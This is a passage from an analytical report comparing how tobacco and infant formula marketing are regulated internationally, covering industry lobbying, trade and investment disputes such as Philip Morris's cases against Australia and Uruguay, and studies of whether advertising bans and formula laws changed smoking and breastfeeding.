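Nestlé was not a member of the association and had kept its distance from it. It accepted rules on products for babies up to twelve months but opposed extending them to toddler milk or banning company-funded training for health workers. In 2007, however, it joined Abbott, Wyeth, Mead Johnson and Fonterra in setting up a new lobby group, the Infant and Pediatric Nutrition Association of the Philippines.

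The new group spent several years lobbying legislators and supported a 2012 bill that would have narrowed the Milk Code to products for babies up to six months and allowed samples in health facilities. The bill's supporters presented it as a matter of women's informed choice. UN agencies and campaigners learned of it only at its third reading. Many sponsors withdrew once they understood what it would do, and the bill failed.

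The evidence has a bias because WHO paid for the study and none of the 17 people interviewed came from industry, although the researchers had invited some. But the main findings rest on letters that the companies and their allies wrote.

Formula companies in the Philippines also changed what they promoted. Clinics in Cebu gave out far fewer samples in the two years after the Milk Code took effect, but the availability of formula for older babies, which the law did not yet cover, rose by 80%. Between 2006 and 2020, sales of infant formula fell by about 6%, while sales of toddler milk rose by 49%. The falling birth rate may explain part of the drop in infant formula sales, but not the growth in toddler milk sales.

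### Article 5.3

Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty addresses this kind of influence. It requires parties, when making and carrying out tobacco policy, to protect it from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry in accordance with national law". The duty falls on governments, so a company that lobbies a minister does not break the treaty, though the government may if it fails to protect its policy.

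The parties adopted guidelines on the article in 2008, based on the principle that the industry's interests and public health conflict fundamentally and irreconcilably. Under these guidelines, governments should meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and do so openly. They should refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements, keep people with tobacco interests off the bodies that set policy, and hold state-owned tobacco companies to the same rules as private ones. A government following the guidelines would have had to turn down Project Cerberus.

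The Code has no equivalent. Its drafters expected industry, governments and consumer groups to cooperate. The campaign brief *Protecting Infant and Young Child Nutrition from Industry Interference and Conflicts* (2023) attributes the slow progress of national laws to lobbying, litigation threats and conflicts of interest.

The treaty secretariat later commissioned a report on interference in international bodies, Bialous (2015), *Article 5.3 and International Tobacco Industry Interference*. INFACT, by then called Corporate Accountability International, co-wrote it. International organisations are a weak point because Article 5.3 binds only the treaty's parties. A handbook from GGTC (2025), a centre that helps governments apply the article, includes case studies of how the UN Global Compact, the International Labour Organization and the Red Cross dealt with the industry.

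### The companies' reply, and COP11

Tobacco companies say they are legitimate stakeholders. During the treaty negotiations, BAT complained of an "unprecedented failure to consult" and argued that shutting out the businesses concerned was bad policymaking. The companies have a point, because they know things that regulators need, such as what their products contain, and a government that never hears from the people it regulates can write unworkable rules. But the guidelines allow a government to ask for information and to hold public hearings, as WHO did in 2000, while ruling out giving companies a share in the decision.

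Tobacco companies also argue that they are now part of the solution because their newer products reduce harm. A smoker who switches completely to a product that does not burn tobacco inhales fewer toxic substances. Whether this improves public health depends on how many smokers switch completely instead of using both kinds of product, and on how many young people who would never have smoked start using the new ones.

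According to *Heated tobacco products*, tobacco companies began developing alternatives to conventional cigarettes in the 1960s, and several of those they later sold, such as R.J. Reynolds's Premier, failed commercially. The companies may have avoided claiming that these products were safer because doing so would have meant admitting that cigarettes were dangerous.

The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, launched in 2017 to fund research on ending smoking, calls itself free from outside control. Its tax returns up to 2023 listed Philip Morris International as its only funder, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*. The foundation changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking in May 2024. Even if Philip Morris is right about its products, it still has a conflict of interest because it sells cigarettes and gains from weaker limits on them.

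The eleventh Conference of the Parties (COP11), held in Geneva in November 2025, was due to discuss how to protect tobacco policy from the industry's "harm reduction" narrative. Governments disagreed, since some promote vaping as a way to quit smoking, and the meeting produced no binding rule on the subject. The treaty's organisers can keep companies out of the room, but each government chooses its own delegates, so the organisers have little control over whom those delegates have met beforehand.

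*Looking back and planning ahead*, a study of New Zealand's repeal of its plan to phase out smoking, found that government MPs regularly used the industry's arguments to defend the repeal, "whether intentional or not". A register of meetings with lobbyists would also miss an MP who had picked up an argument from a newspaper. The GGTC handbook gives little evidence of whether officials follow the rules, because it includes practices that a government has formally adopted or that appear in an official report or on an official website.

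### Why the tobacco record is fuller

Researchers know much more about tobacco companies' intentions than about formula companies' because American courts forced the tobacco companies to hand over internal files. The 1998 settlement with the states also required the companies to publish the documents, which researchers can now search online. Most of what Weishaar and colleagues found, including the growers' association, the BAT legal opinions and Philip Morris's double position, comes from these files.

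Of the 119 tobacco company documents the study draws on, 84 came from BAT and none from Japan Tobacco, so BAT's role may look larger than it was. The companies withheld most of their analyses of the treaty and trade law as confidential legal advice. The evidence on the 2016 meeting near Delhi came from files that Reuters obtained.

No court has opened the formula companies' files on a similar scale. Historians have letters that companies sent to governments, the campaigners' own records, which fill 41 boxes at the Minnesota Historical Society, and the occasional leak, such as the Saunders memo. *Have Faith in Business* relies mainly on the archives of religious groups, the Swiss government and a diplomat who later chaired Nestlé's board. The paediatrician Stewart Forsyth complained that there was no official independent information on whether alleged violations of the Code were genuine or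 what came of them (Medical Xpress, 2010). A violation seen in a hospital shows what a sales representative did, but seldom who ordered it or what head office knew. The shortage of incriminating formula memos is therefore not evidence that formula companies behaved better than tobacco companies.

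## Trade law, investment claims and advertising across borders

A company that fails to stop a national marketing rule may still escape it by turning to another country's law or to an international body. This is called jurisdiction shopping, and formula and tobacco companies have done it in three ways, often with a government's help. In forum shifting, they take a dispute or a standard from a body that favours the rule, such as the World Health Assembly, to one less likely to support it, such as a trade committee. In treaty shopping, they move the ownership of a business to a country whose investment treaty lets them sue over the rule. They also send advertising in from countries that allow it.

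### How food standards gained force in trade law

The Codex Alimentarius is a set of international food standards on matters such as ingredients, additives and labels. WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization run the commission that writes it. Countries do not have to adopt the standards, but ignoring them became much harder in 1995, when governments founded the World Trade Organization (WTO) with a stronger system for settling disputes.

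The WTO's agreement on food safety names the Codex. Its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers product rules such as labelling, requires members to base their rules on international standards, without naming the Codex. The Codex is one of these standards, according to *The Australia* (2021), a legal guide from the McCabe Centre, an Australian cancer-law institute. The agreement presumes that a rule following an international standard is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A stricter rule does not get this presumption, and other members can ask the government to justify it.

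The grounds for complaint also widened in 1995. Earlier trade agreements mainly prevented discrimination against imports. Now a state can also object that a law restricts trade more than necessary or has no scientific basis, even if it treats every company alike. A government that follows WHO's advice on toddler milk is likely to go further than the Codex, and this gives exporting countries grounds to object.

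### Complaints about formula laws

For *What You Don't Know About the Codex Can Hurt You* (2021), Russ, Baker and colleagues searched the WTO's archives for every question, request or complaint about a country's restrictions on selling or marketing formula. They found 245 between 1995 and 2019, none of which was part of a formal dispute.

More than half (135) concerned countries applying to join the WTO. Of the 36 applicants in the period, 30 faced questions about formula or requests for better access to their formula market. Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and Russia each had to answer between 15 and 20 questions. Applicants are in a weak position to refuse because they need existing members' agreement to join.

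The other 110 interventions concerned countries that were already members. Of these, 58 were in the committee on technical barriers to trade and 29 in the WTO's regular reviews of members' trade policies. The United States, the European Union, Australia and New Zealand, all major exporters of formula or milk powder, made the vast majority of them, mostly about poorer countries. Before 2014 they mainly asked whether a rule was transparent and whether it discriminated against imports. Later they intervened far more often and concentrated on the Codex, scientific evidence and the cost to foreign suppliers.

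The total of 245 includes requests for information, so it is not a count of attacks on formula laws. It also misses some pressure, because the WTO has not published all its records on applicants and informal conversations are not recorded. Russ had a grant from Alive & Thrive, which promotes breastfeeding, but anyone can check the WTO documents.

### Guatemala and Thailand

Guatemala's 1983 law based on the Code barred pictures of babies from baby food labels, but the American company Gerber refused to remove its trademark, a baby's face. According to campaigners, Gerber threatened Guatemala with trade sanctions and had the support of the US State Department. In the mid-1990s Guatemala's supreme court decided that the law did not apply to imported products. This left Guatemalan manufacturers under a stricter rule than Gerber, the opposite of the discrimination against imports that trade law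 mainly exists to prevent. No state ever brought a trade case, so no panel ruled on Gerber's argument.

Thailand's experience is better documented. In 2015, during a review of Thai trade policy, the United States and New Zealand suggested that a proposed law on formula marketing did not conform to international standards. In 2016 American delegates raised the matter in the WTO's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade, questioning the criminal penalties and the inclusion of follow-up formula. The European Union, New Zealand and Australia, which was then defending its own rules on cigarette packets at the WTO, joined them in June, and Canada joined later. Thailand faced 21 interventions in 20 months, and nearly all of them questioned its scientific reasoning or cited the Codex.

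The law that Thailand passed was weaker than the draft. It allowed companies to advertise food for young children as long as the public would not mistake it for infant food. It also cut the maximum prison term for illegal advertising from three years to one, and the maximum fine from 300,000 baht to 100,000. American trade and agriculture officials reported that the changes might benefit American exporters. Russ and colleagues conclude that complaints can weaken a law without reaching arbitration. The timing is consistent with this, but it doesn't show how much the complaints contributed, since the companies could also lobby Thai legislators directly.

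### Who writes the Codex

Companies have good reason to influence the Codex because it carries legal weight, and they have much better access there than at WHO. They attend Codex committees as observers, and governments include them in national delegations. At the 2019 meeting of the committee that handles formula, people from industry made up more than 40% of the participants.

The committee was then revising its standard for follow-up formula. UNICEF, IBFAN and sixteen governments wanted to prohibit cross-promotion between toddler milk and infant formula. The United States and the European Union were among those who replied that the term had no clear definition, and the committee removed it from the draft. Toddler milk labels could not refer to infant formula, but nothing explicitly stopped them from looking like infant formula labels.

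Health advocates obtained a footnote in the draft noting that some countries regulate these products as breast-milk substitutes. The United States opposed it, arguing that Codex standards should be global. A government accused of exceeding the Codex could cite the footnote to show that the Codex recognises this approach.

A few weeks before that meeting, Mexico had told the WTO's council on intellectual property that someone should check the proposed ban on cross-promotion against trademark law. Yet Russ and colleagues also list Mexico among the ban's supporters in the Codex committee, without explaining the contradiction. Mexico's trade and health officials may have taken different positions. Tobacco companies tried to create this kind of split when they encouraged trade ministries to take an interest in the tobacco treaty.

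### How Philip Morris sued Australia from Hong Kong

Many pairs of countries have investment treaties, under which each promises to treat the other's investors fairly and lets them sue before arbitrators if it does not. Australia and Hong Kong signed one in 1993. Philip Morris International, an American company with its operational headquarters in Switzerland, used the treaty to challenge Australia's plain packaging law for cigarettes.

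The dates decided the case. They come from the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* (2015):

- On 29 April 2010 the Australian prime minister, Kevin Rudd, announced that the government would legislate for plain packaging.
- On 3 September 2010 the Philip Morris group decided to transfer its Australian subsidiaries to Philip Morris Asia, a company in Hong Kong.
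- On 23 February 2011 it completed the transfer.
- On 21 November 2011 the law was enacted, and Philip Morris Asia began the arbitration the same day.

Philip Morris Asia argued that it had managed the Australian business since 2001. According to IISD, it described the transfer as part of a group-wide effort to "refine, rationalize and streamline" the corporate structure. The arbitrators found that managers in Lausanne had made or approved all the significant decisions before 2011. The company produced no internal documents that properly explained the business case for the transfer, and its main witness did not know the details of the company's corporate strategy.

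Australia did not win every point. The tribunal rejected Australia's argument that its officials' approval of the transfer was invalid because Philip Morris had not disclosed its plan to sue. The tribunal also accepted that the company had acquired the business before the law was enacted, which was early enough for the treaty to apply.

The claim failed because the tribunal considered it an abuse of rights. Under the test it adopted, a company abuses an investment treaty if it restructures to gain the treaty's protection when a specific dispute is already foreseeable. A dispute is foreseeable when there is "a reasonable prospect" that the government will adopt the disputed measure. Philip Morris replied that the law had been uncertain until June 2011, because Australia had changed prime minister, held an election and formed a minority government. But the government had never withdrawn the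 plan, and the arbitrators did not want states with minority governments to have less protection than others. They found that the main, and perhaps only, purpose of the transfer was to gain the right to sue.

The tribunal therefore never decided whether plain packaging violated the treaty. The arbitrators agreed with earlier tribunals that a company may legitimately restructure to protect itself against future disputes in general, so the claim would probably have gone ahead if Philip Morris had moved the shares to Hong Kong before anyone in government proposed plain packaging.

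### The claim against Uruguay

Philip Morris did not need to restructure to sue Uruguay, because two of the companies that sued were Swiss and Switzerland had an investment treaty with Uruguay. In 2010 the companies challenged a 2008 rule that allowed only one version of each cigarette brand, which prevented them from selling a "light" version next to the ordinary one. They also challenged a requirement that health warnings cover 80% of the packet.

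The tribunal dismissed all the claims on 8 July 2016. It held that a partial loss of profits did not amount to the taking of an investment, and that Uruguay had validly used its power to protect public health. It also noted that Uruguay was carrying out its duties under national and international law, including the tobacco convention.

One arbitrator, Gary Born, dissented over the single-version rule, objecting that companies could get round it with "alibi brands" that used slightly different colours and designs. IPKat (2016) reports that he also denied that the treaty gave Uruguay a "margin of appreciation", the discretion that the European human rights court allows governments. His first objection is a fair criticism of the rule's design, but the rule may still be worth having even though companies can partly evade it.

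Philip Morris had to pay the full cost of the arbitration and $7 million towards Uruguay's legal expenses, according to Investment Treaty News' *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*. A published case summary, *Philip Morris Brands Sàrl, Philip Morris Products S.A. and Abal Hermanos S.A*, puts the company's share of those expenses at 70%. Uruguay won on every point after six years of litigation, but these figures imply that it still paid about $3 million of its own legal expenses.

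### Plain packaging at the WTO

Only governments can bring WTO cases. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba, Indonesia and Ukraine began proceedings against Australia, though Ukraine later dropped out. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Australia* (2018) says that the other four had little or no tobacco trade with Australia, and that BAT and Philip Morris International were reportedly giving Honduras and the Dominican Republic legal support and money. Thirty-five other WTO members took part as third parties.

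The complainants argued that plain packaging restricted trade more than necessary and unjustifiably interfered with trademarks. A WTO panel rejected every claim in June 2018. Honduras and the Dominican Republic appealed, and the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, upheld the result in June 2020.

The panel found that Australia's packaging law restricted trade only because it reduced smoking, and Australia imports all its tobacco. This made it very hard for the complainants to name an equally effective alternative that restricted trade less. They suggested raising the minimum purchase age to 21, higher taxes, better public campaigns and vetting packets before sale. But any measure that cut smoking by the same amount would cut imports by the same amount.

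The trademark claim failed largely because WTO law lets a trademark's owner stop others from using the mark but doesn't give the owner a right to use it. A government may restrict the owner's use if it has good enough reasons. Gerber's claim to the baby's face on its labels would have faced the same obstacle.

The complainants also had to prove that plain packaging did not work, which was difficult because Australia had credible studies suggesting that it would. Australia had introduced larger health warnings at the same time, so nobody could cleanly separate the effects of the two measures. The panel did not require Australia to do so, because governments usually adopt tobacco measures in combination. The Appellate Body accepted that research done before a law takes effect can carry more weight than early data on its results, which helps any government that is the first to adopt a measure.

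The tobacco convention helped Australia's case, though not as much as Australia wanted. The convention's guidelines on packaging and advertising recommend that parties consider plain packaging. If the guidelines had counted as an international standard, the panel would have presumed that Australia's law was lawful. The panel decided that they did not, because they let each country design its own packet instead of setting a uniform rule. It did use the convention as evidence that smoking is a grave danger, that packaging is a form of promotion, and that governments broadly agreed on the policy. The Appellate Body approved this use.

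The same reasoning could be used against the Code, since Article 11.1 lets each government apply it in a way that suits its own legal system. WHO officials have argued that WHO recommendations should count as international standards under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. The panel's decision weakens that argument.

### What the delay cost other countries

Australia's law stayed in force from December 2012, throughout the WTO and investment cases, but the litigation affected governments watching from elsewhere. According to Intellectual Property Watch (2018), Australia accused the tobacco industry in 2014 of causing "regulatory chill", which is when governments abandon or postpone a rule because they fear an expensive lawsuit.

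By mid-2018 seven countries had adopted plain packaging, all of them developed countries that could afford to fight the tobacco industry, according to *WTO's decision on plain packaging* (Devex). The lawyer Jonathan Liberman told Devex that the industry's strategy combined "threats and actual cases". By June 2020 at least 15 countries had followed Australia, according to the McCabe Centre. Some of those laws were probably in preparation before the 2018 ruling, so the increase is only rough evidence that governments had been waiting for it, and the laws that health ministers decided not to propose can't be counted.

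### Advertising from abroad

A country that bans tobacco advertising can still receive it from its neighbours. Article 13 of the tobacco convention imposes duties on the country where the advertising originates and gives rights to the country that receives it.

Under Article 13.2, a party's advertising ban must cover cross-border advertising that originates in its territory, "subject to the legal environment and technical means available" to it. Under the 2008 guidelines, published by WHO, a party should apply its ban even to a magazine printed for export or a web page aimed only at foreigners, and should prevent its own citizens and companies from promoting tobacco in other countries.

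Article 13.7 confirms that a party which bans some form of tobacco advertising has the "sovereign right" to ban it when it comes from abroad, with penalties equal to those at home. Governments could probably have done this anyway, but the article removes doubt about whether health policy justifies it. A government that treats foreign and local advertisers the same also gives exporters less to complain about under trade law. Under the guidelines, the ban should cover any internet content that people in the country can see, whether or not the advertiser was targeting them.

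A government cannot easily punish an advertiser who has no office or property in the country. The guidelines therefore recommend making others in the chain responsible, according to how much control they have. Those who produce or publish content should not include tobacco advertising. Social networks should remove it once they know about it. Search engines and internet providers should block access to it, though governments may limit this duty to reasonable efforts. Even if the advertiser is abroad, a government can usually enforce its law against at least one of these companies.

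Nearly 140 countries or jurisdictions prohibit tobacco advertising on the internet, according to the Global Alliance for Tobacco Control's *Draft decision and the proposed Specific Guidelines to Address Cross-Border Tobacco Advertising* (2024), but people still see it on their screens. *New (Digital) Rules for a New (Digital) World*, by STOP, a campaign group that monitors the tobacco industry, gives the example of Netflix's *Formula 1: Drive to Survive*, which shows racing teams with their sponsors' branding.

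In February 2024, at the tenth Conference of the Parties (COP10) in Panama, governments adopted extra guidelines that extend the bans to digital platforms. Under the guidelines, parties should also notify each other of advertising that crosses their borders, share monitoring data, help each other with enforcement and jointly develop technology for finding advertisements. This addresses the problem that the sending country can stop an advertisement at its source but has little incentive to do so if its own population never sees it.

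The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Strengthened Guidance on Social Media Marketing Will Help Countries to Curb Online* (2024) said the agreement would "significantly limit" how companies target young people. The guidelines don't bind anyone directly, so that depends on governments putting them into law. The 2008 guidelines raised the possibility of a separate protocol on cross-border advertising, which would bind the states that joined it. The parties have not negotiated one, and none of the fourteen decisions listed for their November 2025 meeting in the WHO FCTC's *Decisions* (2025) has advertising in its title.

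### Why some rules survived

Australia and Uruguay won the cases that went to judgment, while Guatemala and Thailand backed down over complaints that never became cases. Money is part of the reason, since Australia could afford to defend its law for nearly a decade. WTO committees also don't rule on complaints, so Thailand could answer the same question about its evidence at meeting after meeting without getting a decision in its favor.

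An agreed international standard helps most when it comes from a body that trade law recognises. Thailand could cite the Code and WHO's guidance, but its critics could cite the Codex, which counts for more at the WTO. Australia did not gain a legal presumption from the tobacco convention's guidelines, but no one could point to another international text that treated plain packaging as excessive.

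The complainants had to show that Australia's plain packaging law achieved nothing. Australia needed only credible research that they could not refute, not proof of exactly how much the law reduced smoking. The case would have been much easier to win against a government with no research.

Equal treatment may be the simplest condition to meet, because it depends on how the government drafts its law. Plain packaging applied to every brand, whoever made it. By contrast, the United States banned clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but exempted menthol ones, which American companies made. Indonesia complained, and in 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that reducing youth smoking was a legitimate aim but ruled that the ban discriminated against Indonesian cigarettes.

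## Whether the restrictions changed smoking and infant feeding

The plain packaging case concerned the effect of a single law. The tobacco convention and the Code as a whole are harder to judge because either could have failed at several stages. Governments might have passed the same laws without an international text, companies might have moved their marketing to places the laws did not reach, and people might have smoked or bought formula anyway, even where marketing fell. There is much more evidence on tobacco than on formula, but researchers still disagree about what the convention achieved.

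### From the texts to national laws

Tobacco laws are far stricter than they were before the treaty. Hiilamo and Glantz (2021), in *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures*, compared countries' laws in the late 1990s with those of 2018 and 2019. For the 1990s, they used handbooks compiled by the tobacco companies' documentation centre, because the only comprehensive records were the industry's own. They also estimated how much a country's odds of having each measure changed with each year since it ratified the treaty, controlling for income and state capacity.

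| Measure | Countries with it, late 1990s | Countries with it, 2018–19 | Change in odds per year since ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban in pubs | 0% | 40% | +13% |
| Smoking ban in indoor offices | 7% | 45% | +13% |
| Large picture warnings on packets | 0% | 58% | +17% |
| Ban on tobacco sponsorship | 11% | 30% | +10% (not significant) |
| Ban on advertising in shops | 12% | 51% | +8% (not significant) |
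| Taxes at least 75% of the price | 13% | 20% | −11% (not significant) |

Ratification is clearly linked to smoke-free laws and packet warnings, but only weakly to advertising bans. The treaty may have done little to spread advertising bans, though an effect would be hard to detect because most countries ratified within a few years of one another, leaving little difference in timing to compare. The treaty sets no target tax rate, and tax decisions usually belong to finance ministries, which often have closer contacts with the industry.

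*Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention* (Gravely, Giovino and colleagues, 2017) covers 116 parties to the treaty and ten countries outside it. Between 2007 and 2014, the number of parties with a complete advertising ban rose from 4 to 16. None of the ten non-parties, which included the United States, Switzerland and Indonesia, had one in either year. But these governments may have stayed out because they had little interest in tobacco control, in which case they would have been slow to act with or without a treaty.

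Nobody can make this comparison for the Code, because the Assembly recommended it to every member on the same day and it required no ratification. The Code clearly shaped some laws, since Guatemala's 1983 law and the Philippine Milk Code drew on it directly. But countries adopted such laws slowly, with the total rising from 25 countries in 1983 to 146 in 2024, and an effect that takes forty years to appear is hard to separate from other changes over the same period.

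### Where the advertising went

The tobacco guidelines warn that companies that lose one kind of advertising move their money to others. *The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption* (Saffer, 2003) explains why this weakens partial bans. Losing some options can make a company's advertising budget less effective, but the company need not spend less, and it may even spend more to win back lost sales. A ban reduces consumption only if it leaves the company few good alternatives.

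The United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971. *Advertising bans as a means of tobacco control policy* (Quentin, Neubauer and colleagues, 2007), a review of earlier research, cites one study that found total advertising spending fell at first while spending on print rose strongly. Another study found that spending tripled between 1970 and 1980, while American prices roughly doubled. The ban also ended a rule that had required broadcasters to run one anti-smoking message for every five cigarette advertisements, so viewers lost those warnings too.

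Formula companies also moved between products, as in the Philippines, where the Milk Code at first left out formula for older babies.

### Partial and comprehensive bans

If Saffer's argument is right, a ban on every kind of tobacco marketing should reduce smoking and a ban on a few kinds should not. Saffer and Chaloupka (1999), in *Tobacco Advertising*, tested this on 22 mostly rich countries over about twenty years. They compared each country with itself over time and allowed for prices, incomes and unemployment. Comprehensive bans reduced tobacco consumption by 6.3%, and limited bans had little or no effect.

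The National Cancer Institute's *The Economics of Tobacco and Tobacco Control* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for high-income countries and finds that comprehensive bans reduce tobacco use more in poorer countries. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Comprehensive Bans on Tobacco Advertising, Promotion, and Sponsorship Effectively Decreases Tobacco Use* (2026) cites a study of 66 countries in which comprehensive bans reduced consumption by 11.7% and partial bans had no significant effect.

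These effects are moderate. The National Cancer Institute estimates that a 10% rise in cigarette prices from a tax increase reduces tobacco use by 2.5% to 5% in most countries. A comprehensive ban that cuts consumption by 6.3% therefore has about the same effect as a price rise of 13% to 25%.

The claim that partial bans do nothing has weaker support. *The impact of tobacco control policies on smoking initiation*, a study of eleven European countries, describes Blecher's research on 52 countries from 1990 to 2005, which found that limited bans also reduced consumption significantly. Some researchers doubted the evidence on bans of any kind. Hoffman and Tan's *Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects* (2015) found four reviews of advertising restrictions, none of which showed a clear reduction in smoking.

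The review by Quentin and colleagues, one of the four, covered 24 studies. Eighteen found lower consumption after a ban, but the fall was statistically significant in only ten. Fifteen of the 24 concerned the narrow 1971 American broadcast ban. Saffer adds that national spending figures are poorly suited to detecting an effect, because tobacco companies advertise so heavily to take customers from one another that a small change in national spending hardly changes total sales. Studies that compare places with different amounts of advertising are more likely to find an effect, and generally do.

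The newest review is more favourable to bans. Saad, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship bans on smoking prevalence*, combined 16 studies and found that people under a ban had 20% lower odds of smoking and a 37% lower risk of starting. If 25% of adults smoke, 20% lower odds would reduce that to about 21%. Results varied greatly between studies, so the average is a poor guide to what a ban would do in any particular country.

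According to BMJ Group, which publishes the journal, most of the studies were observational, had no direct comparison group, and covered only partial bans. If the result is right, partial bans can have some effect. A partial ban can mean anything from a ban on television advertising alone to a ban on everything except displays in shops. The more kinds of marketing a law still allows, the more easily a company can shift its spending to them.

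The same review found no effect on quitting. Advertising may matter more for recruiting new smokers than for keeping existing ones, who are already dependent. But only three of the studies looked at quitting, and many of their participants dropped out.

### Three studies of the treaty and smoking

Advertising bans are only one part of the treaty, so researchers have also tried to estimate the combined effect of its policies. Gravely and colleagues studied five policies in 126 countries: high taxes, smoke-free public places, large warnings, complete advertising bans, and help with quitting. They compared the number of policies each country brought up to WHO's highest standard between 2007 and 2014 with the change in its smoking rate between 2005 and 2015. The average share of people aged 15 and over who smoked fell from 24.7% to 22.2%. Each additional policy brought up to the highest standard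 was associated with a further fall of 1.57 percentage points, or 0.94 after allowing for region, income and treaty membership.

Countries often adopt several measures together, so the study could not measure how much the advertising bans contributed. The measures may not have caused the whole fall in smoking, since strict laws may be easier to pass when smoking is already becoming unpopular. The link between measures and smoking was about the same in countries that had joined the treaty and those that had not. This fits the view that the treaty works mainly by getting governments to adopt measures, and that the measures work in any country.

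Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, asked whether the treaty had changed the worldwide trend in cigarette consumption. They collected figures on cigarettes per adult in 71 countries from 1970 to 2015 and used an interrupted time series, which checks whether a trend changes after a particular event. Consumption had been falling worldwide since about 1985, and it fell no faster after governments adopted the treaty in 2003. They also found no worldwide effect using a separate model that forecast each country's smoking from its economy, politics and tobacco industry.

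The world figure combines two opposite changes. By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than modelled forecasts, while adults in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more.

Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, used the same method on 170 countries and found that the treaty did reduce smoking. Ten years after ratification, smoking among people aged 10 to 24 was 7.5% lower in relative terms than the earlier trend implied, so roughly 11% of them smoked instead of 12%. They estimated that this meant 24 million fewer young smokers, with a margin of error from 0.4 million to 47.6 million. In the 23 countries that also raised the tax share of cigarette prices by at least ten percentage points, youth smoking fell 21.8% below trend, compared with 7.1%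 elsewhere.

### Why the studies disagree

The two studies that used interrupted time series made different choices at almost every step.

| | Hoffman and colleagues | Paraje and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they measured | Cigarettes per adult | Share of people aged 10 to 24 who smoke |
| Countries | 71, including China | 170, excluding China |
| Earlier trend | From 1970 | The ten years before ratification |
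| When the treaty starts | 2003 for every country, with other dates as checks | The year each country ratified |
| Data | Production, trade and sales records | Surveys, with modelled figures for missing years |

Both results could be correct. If incomes rise, existing smokers can afford more cigarettes, so consumption per adult may go up while fewer teenagers start. The treaty's effect on young people would then take decades to show in total sales.

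Hoffman and colleagues got the same worldwide result when they left out China, even though state-owned companies supply most of its market and youth smoking there rose from 10.7% to 13.1% after ratification. They also found no effect when they used each country's own starting date, so the choice of date does not explain the disagreement either.

The studies even differ on which countries improved. Paraje and colleagues found the largest gains in low-income countries, while in high-income countries the decline in youth smoking slowed after ratification. This is almost the reverse of the 2019 result. Only five of the 71 countries in the 2019 study were low-income, so it provides little evidence about the group where the later study found the largest gains. Low-income countries also tend to have the fewest surveys and to rely most on modelled figures.

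The 2019 study excluded modelled data of this kind because filling the gaps smooths out the sudden changes that the method is meant to detect. Paraje and colleagues acknowledged the problem and reran their analysis on 65 countries with more surveys, with similar results. They objected in turn that consumption in the 1970s is a poor guide to what would have happened after 2005. But a short baseline is also risky, because small changes in a fitted curve can make a large difference when it is extended. For some results, including the 24 million, they fitted a curve to about ten years of figures and extended it for another ten.

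Some countries acted before they ratified. In 109 of the 171 countries for which the 2024 study had data, youth smoking had peaked before ratification. If a government banned advertising in 2001 because it expected a treaty, the ban would improve the trend before ratification and make the treaty's effect look smaller. The 2019 study tested for this by moving its starting point back to 1999, which it gives as the year negotiations began, and again found no change. The treaty's effects may also appear late, because countries can take years to pass laws after ratifying.

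Neither study has a comparison group of similar countries unaffected by the treaty. Nearly every country joined, and the treaty may still have affected the few that did not, through neighbours, campaigners and companies' decisions about where to sell. Other things changed at about the same time, including the start in 2008 of a WHO programme, funded by the Gates and Bloomberg foundations, that helped countries with tobacco laws. The treaty may have attracted that money, in which case it deserves some credit for the programme's effects, but nobody can observe what would have happened if governments had failed to agree in 2003.

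Hoffman and colleagues suggest that companies may have responded to strict laws in rich countries by moving their marketing to poorer ones. If so, the treaty would have lowered smoking in some places and raised it in others. Rising incomes in poorer countries could also explain this pattern, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

More recent smoking trends don't closely match how strict the laws are. WHO members aimed to cut smoking by 30% between 2010 and 2025. According to *Placing smoking prevalence in the context of tobacco control measures in Europe*, a 2025 article, only WHO's African and South-East Asian regions were on course, and Europe was heading for a 17% cut. Yet Gravely and colleagues, using WHO's earlier estimates, had reported that smoking was rising in West and Middle Africa up to 2015. Either the trend there reversed quickly or WHO's estimates changed.

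### Formula laws and breastfeeding

The evidence on formula usually comes from comparing countries. WHO and UNICEF's 2026 status report links stronger laws with higher rates of exclusive and continued breastfeeding. PMNCH reported that exclusive breastfeeding averaged 54% in countries whose laws closely follow the Code and 24% in countries with no such laws.

This thirty-point gap is probably much larger than the effect of the laws, because the two groups of countries also differ in income. Several rich countries have no law, and many of the strictest laws are in Africa. Families in rich countries can afford formula and have clean water to mix it with, so they have less reason to avoid it.

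Maternity leave also affects infant feeding figures. A mother who has to return to work six weeks after giving birth may need formula even if she has never seen an advertisement for it. A government that passes a strict marketing law to protect breastfeeding may also provide longer leave and train more midwives, in which case a simple comparison between countries would overstate the law's effect.

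Older habits may matter most. Almost all the poor mothers in WHO's 1970s interviews already breastfed from birth, so part of today's gap may be older than the laws. Low formula use can also make a strict law easier to pass, because a country where few people buy formula has a smaller industry to oppose it.

The exclusive breastfeeding rate is a loose measure of the effect of restricting formula marketing. Exclusive breastfeeding means that a baby receives nothing else, not even water. In many poor countries the usual alternative is water, animal milk or porridge, which formula companies don't advertise. A health campaign that persuaded mothers to stop giving water would raise the rate without changing formula use.

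A better test would follow countries before and after they changed their laws and compare them with similar countries that had not. Pakistan's provinces passed their acts at different times and Azerbaijan later dropped several of its bans, so researchers could check whether breastfeeding rose in the provinces that acted first or fell in Azerbaijan. But breastfeeding surveys are often years apart, and any effect would be hard to see where nobody enforces the law, as in Afghanistan.

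The Philippines has the closest thing to a before-and-after record, though with no comparison country. The fall in free samples at the Cebu clinics is fairly direct evidence that a law changed marketing. It is less clear whether the law also changed feeding, because mothers who no longer get formula from the clinic can buy it in a shop.

### What formula sales add

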